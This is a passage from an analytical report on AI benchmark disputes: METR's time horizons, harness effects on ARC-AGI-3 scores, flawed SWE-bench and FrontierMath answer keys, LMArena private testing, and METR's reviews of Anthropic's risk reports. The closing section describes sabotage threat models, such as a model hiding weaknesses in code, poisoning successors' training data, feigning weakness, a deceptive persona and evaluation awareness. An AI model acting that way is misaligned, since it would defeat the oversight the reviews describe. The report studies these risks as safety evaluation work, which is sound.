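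Witkin also worries that models had seen some of the answers in training. About a third of the larger collection from which METR drew most of its original tasks had public solutions. In Time Horizon 1.1, about 15% of tasks have public solutions, and leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the AI research problems, all of which are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere. METR's explanation is that a handful of tasks can change the result substantially, which is plausible but depends partly on Anthropic's statement being true.

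### The 50% bar

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, some people online concluded that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only because METR requires a success rate of just 50%. He argued that this threshold doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with current AI systems, and that at 80% or 95% the existing tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement.

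METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released shortly before it, but a slightly shorter 80% horizon, at 27 minutes against 32. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

That expectation is hard to check. The formula has only two parameters, so METR can't fit the top of the curve separately from the middle, and the choice of curve affects the 80% horizon most. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass 99% of them, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Marcus is right that no data exist at these levels, but METR could not get them just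 by requiring a higher success rate on its present tasks.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell the first group from the second would have a fairly reliable tool, but the horizon doesn't show which tasks belong to which group.

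The appropriate success rate for calculating a time horizon depends on the question. METR acknowledges that some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds more than 98% of the time, particularly when errors are harmful and hard to spot. For an attacker who can retry after each failure, a rate far below 50% may be enough.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and allow software to check the result. Real work often lacks all three. In a list of differences that Witkin quotes, METR notes that its tasks never require a model to deal with other agents and seldom penalize a single mistake. In the original study, METR rated most tasks on 16 such features of "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

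The 30% figure is out of date, since it covers models released up to March 2025, but the underlying problem remains. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

METR replies in part that horizons have grown exponentially in other fields too, though their lengths differ. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. In an exchange published by Transformer, Witkin answered that these other tests share the same faults, because many use guessed human times and developers train their models heavily on similar tasks. One METR author concedes much of this, saying that any task software can grade can also become a training exercise, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do to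 avoid overestimating real performance.

Developers have begun to publish data that allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

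As a rough illustration, applying METR's formula to those figures gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work of just under an hour in March and just over two hours in October. Both are far below the levels on METR's chart, but the implied doubling time of about five months is not much slower than METR's recent trend. The calculation uses only two points for each month and assumes that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents similar work throughout.

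In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a harsher conclusion using the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. He estimates that this horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

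Some of that gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might be as much as ten times faster. Naam's multiples also compare real work with extrapolated horizons, not measured ones. By his account, METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Familiarity with the project could explain most of a fifteenfold gap, but not a gap of 33 or 41 times. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against extending METR's line to newer models than against METR's measurements.

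### METR's update of 20 November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues addressed some of these objections in METR's November update. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

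Two of the new tests show what METR meant by judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The contrast matters because training with reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once, but is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue. The results of those decisions may take months to appear, and people may disagree about them. If the gains in coding do not carry over to such decisions, a model could have a time horizon of weeks and still be unable to run a research project.

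The longer tasks directly address the complaint that METR had too few of them. They may also worsen the problem with human times, because few people will spend weeks on a test and METR's estimates of task length have been less accurate than timed attempts. Fithian had recommended in October that readers interpret time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks grew to include longer tasks. The update has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics and another on how METR estimated difficulty.

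The judgement tasks partly address Witkin's complaint about realism, but they are not scored automatically. METR's own staff decide whether a design is useful, and other experts might be stricter or more lenient. Neither kind of new task addresses Marcus's objection, which is about the success rate and not the choice of tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

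### How people quote the chart

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had competed to beat each other's scores. It also said it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. METR's author, by contrast, wrote in January that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

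News reports also treat a doubling of the horizon as a doubling of ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. For Claude Opus 4.5, doubling the horizon with the same slope would raise the chance of success on an eight-hour task from 43% to 53%, a useful gain that few people would call twice as good. METR adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

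A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, but readers also commonly mistake it for 12 hours of independent work by the model. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't extend to other kinds of work. For example, METR's author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR is partly responsible for misreadings of its chart. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the original technical paper in 2025 for its careful warnings but complained that METR's blog and social media posts had dropped them. METR's chart page now corrects most of the common misreadings, and its January list of limitations is blunter than what many of its critics have written. But these warnings reach fewer people than the chart does. Lee found the exact interval for Opus 4.6 by hovering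 over its dot on METR's website, and readers who see only a screenshot can't do this.

METR's author still stands by the long-run trend, which he considers more important than the horizon of any particular model. The evidence on human times mostly supports him about the past but gives much less support to forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to METR's results, and all four matched the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the time horizon in its own model of AI progress, which assumes that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. According to METR's author, changing the one parameter that controls this acceleration can move the model's predicted date for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

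## When the harness, the answer key or the choice of scores is disputed

METR builds and runs the tests behind its chart, but anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark and publish a score. As a result, two organisations often report different scores for the same model. They may have used different harnesses, or one may have corrected mistakes in the answer key or published only the best of several attempts.

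### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize released the third version of its puzzle series, a collection of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of whether an agent can explore an unfamiliar setting and infer its goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%.

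ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal interface and instructions in its official harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the skill of whoever built the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a test that supports this choice. With a handcrafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

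OpenAI objected in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

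OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings available to every API customer if testers reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this created "a potential parity issue" between developers.

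His reply did not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on a set that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol had done better on them than on the unpublished set under the official harness, so it is unclear which model benefited from the use of different games.

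When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it on the unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

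| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

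Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, probably because, as OpenAI had said in July, a model that remembers its plans does not need to rethink the game on every move. ARC Prize runs each condition only once, so small differences within a column mean little, but run-to-run variation can't explain the 37-point gap between the two best scores.

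ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between developers and now reports both figures, with labels. All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A smaller developer whose model needs an expensive run could reasonably ask for the same exception.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. Its results table listed that score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra ran with two changed settings but did not mention that the other models ran without them.

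The comparison spread widely. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated it. On the Standard harness, Astra gained 55 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 92 in OpenAI's table. With OpenAI's preferred settings for both models, the gain is about 62 points, although GPT-5.6 Sol's score then comes from the public games. Astra was a very large advance by either measure, but OpenAI's table exaggerated the gain by about half or more.

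The claim of human parity also depends on the harness. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it was using the adapter. ARC Prize called this a milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, meaning a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The Next Web also reported that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. Whether that result would satisfy Chollet's rule depends on how much knowledge of the games Nvidia built into the harness.

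### How much a harness changes coding scores

The harness also has a large effect on scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix real software. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that switching the harness alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* read these figures as percentage points, which is probably what Epoch meant. The best published score on the benchmark had risen by six points in the half-year to February 2026, so changing the harness could affect a score more than months of progress.

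Other choices matter less on simpler tests. Epoch varied the instructions and settings for one model on a multiple-choice science test and got scores between 74% and 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points from chance. Epoch did not consider the differences statistically significant. How a tester connects to a model can matter more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points between its own interface and a common standard one.

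Limits on an agent's turns and spending can also distort a trend. Scale Labs' page for *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, gives GPT-5 a score of 23.3% in its description and 41.8% in its ranking. Scale limited some runs to 50 turns and capped their cost, but allowed others 250 turns with no cost cap. That difference probably explains much of the gap, though Scale does not say so explicitly.

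OpenAI later cited a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months as evidence of how fast models had improved on this benchmark. If the 23.3% score reflects tight limits, part of the rise came from loosening them. If the starting score were 41.8%, the gain would be about 39 points instead of 57.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, gave every model the same simple command-line harness. Scores rose significantly when Epoch overhauled its own standard harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch then retested key models and removed the older scores from its default chart, so that readers would not mistake a better harness for a better model.

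### What 59.4% of the audited problems means

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug that programmers reported and fixed in a public software project. The model sees the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its solution passes if it satisfies automated tests, some of which check the fix and others that nothing else has broken. These tests are the answer key, and they were written to check one particular fix, not every valid one.

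OpenAI knew this when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as a more reliable, human-validated test.

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems for *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem didn't specify. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a model that fixed the fault with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the problem described. One problem described a single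 fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. The other 5.1% with serious flaws had different defects.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 of the 138 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. It is not representative of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and a problem with a faulty test is much more likely to end up in that group.

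The 16.4% error rate is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. o3 repeatedly passed the tests for those problems, so the tests accept some solutions, but they could still accept bad ones. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark, and it now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". An auditor would need a random sample that included problems the models had passed to estimate the true error rate.

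In a forum discussion, kmdupree's *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, one of the benchmark's creators put the top score at 93.9%. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that scored 93.9% failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. Some flaws may have been less severe than OpenAI thought, or the model may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers in training.

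OpenAI had evidence that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting from a later release of the software that the tests required but the problem description did not mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers while questioning the models and could have given hints, but OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand.

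The tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR showed solutions that had passed the automated tests to people who maintain such software, and they would have rejected many. METR did not show them solutions that had failed, but assumed they would reject those too, because reviewers had already screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid work. OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, undermines that assumption, but not METR's finding about the solutions that passed.

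### A developer as auditor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. After OpenAI's Codex agents examined the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

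These percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark. If OpenAI had reported the engineers' result as a share of audited tasks, as it did in February, the figure would have been 87%. The estimate may again be low, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter passed. In October 2026, Scale's page for the benchmark still had no mention of the audit.

A developer that audits a test on which it competes has an interest in blaming the test for its model's failures, because that makes the model look better. OpenAI's first audit was especially open to this bias because it examined only problems that an OpenAI model had struggled with. That method finds many faulty tests that lower a model's score and few that inflate it. OpenAI also chose when to stop reporting scores on a benchmark where, according to its co-creator, Anthropic later held the top score.

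But the evidence that OpenAI distorted the results is weak. Its contamination findings made its own GPT-5.2 look worse, and it was embarrassing to retract its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. The second audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers had to reach their own judgment before they saw the agents' analysis. Outsiders can check much of the work because the problems are public. For example, anyone can open the description in the "get_annotation" case and see that the name is missing. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic could not examine the evidence in this way.

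A developer's audit can be good evidence of the individual faults it documents, but it is weaker evidence of how common faults are, because the rate it finds depends on which tasks the developer chose to examine. An outside group could cheaply estimate how common they are by drawing a random sample of tasks and publishing a verdict on each. Developers have the money and the unpublished model runs that audits need, and without OpenAI's audits the field might have kept using both benchmarks for longer.

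### Epoch's repair of FrontierMath

Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark OpenAI had funded, but it chose to repair the test instead of abandoning it. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It thought most of these were valid and promised to publish new scores after people had checked the flags.

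The corrected version came out a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The corrected and removed problems make up 42% of the 350 in the full original benchmark. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

Errors matter a great deal in a set this small. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers. If all 19 faulty problems had rejected correct answers, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62% on the old version. A digest of Epoch's posts, backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, stated that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. One would expect this if the errors had held back all the models to much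 the same degree. The errors therefore distorted comparisons between models less than claims about how much research-level mathematics AI could do.

Epoch had made smaller corrections before. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found a wording mistake in one Tier 4 problem and gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10% on that tier. The only models to solve it were two versions of GPT-5.2, and Epoch adjusted the scores.

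The same round of testing provided some evidence on an older worry that OpenAI could tune its models to the problems it had access to. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the problems held out from OpenAI and 18% of the others. A model tuned to the problems OpenAI could see should have done better on those. The groups contained only about 20 and 28 problems and may have differed in difficulty, so the result does not rule out a small advantage from that access.

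### Private attempts on LMArena

Even when the harness and the scoring are sound, a developer can gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In 2025 this practice caused a dispute over LMArena, a website that ranks models using votes from visitors, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer.

In April of that year Meta advertised a second-place score for its Llama 4 Maverick model. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned to appeal to voters, and the released version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer and that it was updating its policies to support fair, reproducible evaluations. The Next Web reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results.

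Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went well beyond one model. They found that LMArena let a few developers test many versions privately and withdraw any they did not want to publish. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Developers can use such data to train models that voters will like.

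Private testing inflates a score even when no version is better than the rest. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of five points. The highest score will on average be about ten points too high because it belongs to the luckiest version, and a competitor that submits one version gets no such boost.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading analysis. It had described its policy on pre-release testing in March 2024, and it argued that a developer who submits more models is not treating others unfairly. It refused to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not test them. It was more open to changing how it chooses which models voters compare.

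Readers can't tell whether a score was the first attempt or the best of 27, and letting any developer submit more versions doesn't change that. LMArena could publish the number of attempts without revealing anything about the unreleased models. It could also rank a released model only on votes cast after the developer chose it, since any luck in the earlier votes would not carry over to the new ones. Neither change would stop a developer from raising its score by pleasing voters without making its model more useful.

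Developers choose among results on other benchmarks too. OpenAI's Astra announcement reports the model's highest score on each benchmark at any reasoning effort. For ARC-AGI-3 that was 99.9% at high effort, although the draft OpenAI had sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. Fortune found, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI had changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it. The reported hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under new conditions until the number improves.

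Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, took a milder view, because models, harnesses and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published score. This would take little work for a developer with an honest reason for the revision.

### Where a rerun is not enough

Epoch could settle the dispute over FrontierMath's errors by correcting the answer key and scoring the models again, because a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. SWE-bench Verified is harder to fix, because rewriting its 82 faulty tests would not help with models that have already seen the solutions. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. Such tests are less prone to contamination but harder for outsiders to check, and FrontierMath's errors remained for more than a year in a set that few people could inspect.

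The ARC-AGI-3 dispute began partly as a factual question about whether the official harness was holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. OpenAI answered that question with a rerun, and ARC Prize published both figures, so readers can see the size of the effect. But more runs would not resolve the remaining disagreement. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the plain harness, while OpenAI thinks that tests should match the way people use its products.

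Someone deciding which developer has the better general-purpose model has good reason to prefer the 62.7% score. A safety evaluator has more reason to care about the 99.9% score, because the adapter uses features that any API customer can turn on, including one who wants to cause harm. OpenAI uses benchmark results to make decisions about safeguards as well as to advertise. A harness that discards a model's plans or a test that rejects correct work is dangerous for safeguard decisions, because it could make a model appear to fall short of a threshold it has reached.

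## How outside reviews test a developer's own risk report

To judge whether a model is too dangerous to use, a developer has to combine benchmark scores, even undisputed ones, with what it knows about the model's training, behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic publishes this reasoning in its risk reports, and by November 2026 METR had published five reviews of them. In these reviews, METR mostly checked Anthropic's arguments and asked for more evidence rather than retesting the models.

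### The procedure and the 2025 pilot

Anthropic drafts a report arguing that risk is at a particular level, such as "very low". METR reads a fuller version than the public will see, asks the company questions and comments on the draft, which Anthropic may then revise. METR gives separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the argument for it, because a developer can reach the right conclusion through poor reasoning, and the same reasoning may lead to a wrong conclusion about a more capable model.

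The two organisations first tried this in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of its successors.

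Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR more than the public text: the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. It then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle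 about the report.

METR graded the main claims in Anthropic's report on whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It found no "critical" problems, meaning problems severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

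METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give a weak model fewer chances to cause harm. METR replied that a model could mislead researchers about the long-term trend and wait for a better opportunity. METR still thought a model as limited as Opus 4 was unlikely to carry out significant sabotage.

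Anthropic fixed many of the faults before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. The fixes improved the published report, but readers saw only the revised argument, so they couldn't judge how well Anthropic had reasoned without METR's help.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

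METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It published one review of the version Anthropic had sent on 11 February and another of a revised version dated 3 March. METR recommended that readers use the first review because it assessed the report as METR had originally received it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It was mainly worried that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tested whether the model behaves as intended. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

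METR wrote that it would have been less confident if customers had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence to use, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A reviewer working before launch would have had to rely much more on the arguments that METR considered weak.

### The staff survey in the February report

In its 8 May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

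Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Such a survey needs to distinguish a model that saves a researcher an hour a day from one that does most of the researcher's job. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these, so a larger sample alone would not have solved the problem.

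Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR classed this as a significant issue, though it did not suggest in its summary that the error was deliberate. The survey was small, so one answer mattered more than it would have in a survey of thousands. Each "no" was part of the evidence that staff had not seen a dangerous capability, and someone who skips a question may simply be unsure.

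METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

The most important criticism was that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether it could substantially speed up AI research long before that. A model that can't replace researchers may still let them work much faster, and by the autumn METR was investigating this at Anthropic.

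METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. As with the sabotage report, METR agreed only because of evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released the model.

Anthropic then prepared a revised report. METR reviewed the planned changes, expected the public version to match them in substance, and promised to review it again if any differences affected its opinion. The main problem remained, and METR wrote in its updated review that the report still did not adequately support its conclusion.

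### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long and covered February to July, on 14 August 2026. A blogger's commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before. Its models now scored so well on its best tests of research tasks that these could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

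Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the Trust had not done so and urged it to request one next time. METR reviewed two of the report's sections that autumn, and its review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

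The section on automated research led to a more serious disagreement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code added to its products and internal systems. The company said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

METR published its review of this section on 5 November, along with a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It had compared the public risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

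Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave the figures behind the dispute. Anthropic stated in its public report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore literally true, but it would also have been true if progress had sped up by only 10%. Readers could not tell that the figure was so close to two, the level at which Anthropic had promised to take further precautions.

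In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it too weak. In November, it had seen private numbers that made the situation look more serious than the public report did, and it could not have made this criticism without them. The review also took 12 weeks to appear. If Anthropic really was improving its models at nearly twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 12 weeks as it would have made in about five months at the old rate.

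### How METR measured the acceleration

In a separate assessment, METR addressed the gap it had identified in May. It examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

METR studied the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. It drew on internal documents and on records of training methods, computing power and spending on AI agents. Despite the redactions, METR could publish its results on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so researchers can compare models from different years.

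METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

METR also considered the redacted evidence in reaching its overall judgement. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. In a passage of the report quoted by thezvi, METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

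Three unreleased models had a large influence on the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gave their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. thezvi thought these models ruled out the explanation that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace, though he acknowledged that one could argue this from the public models alone.

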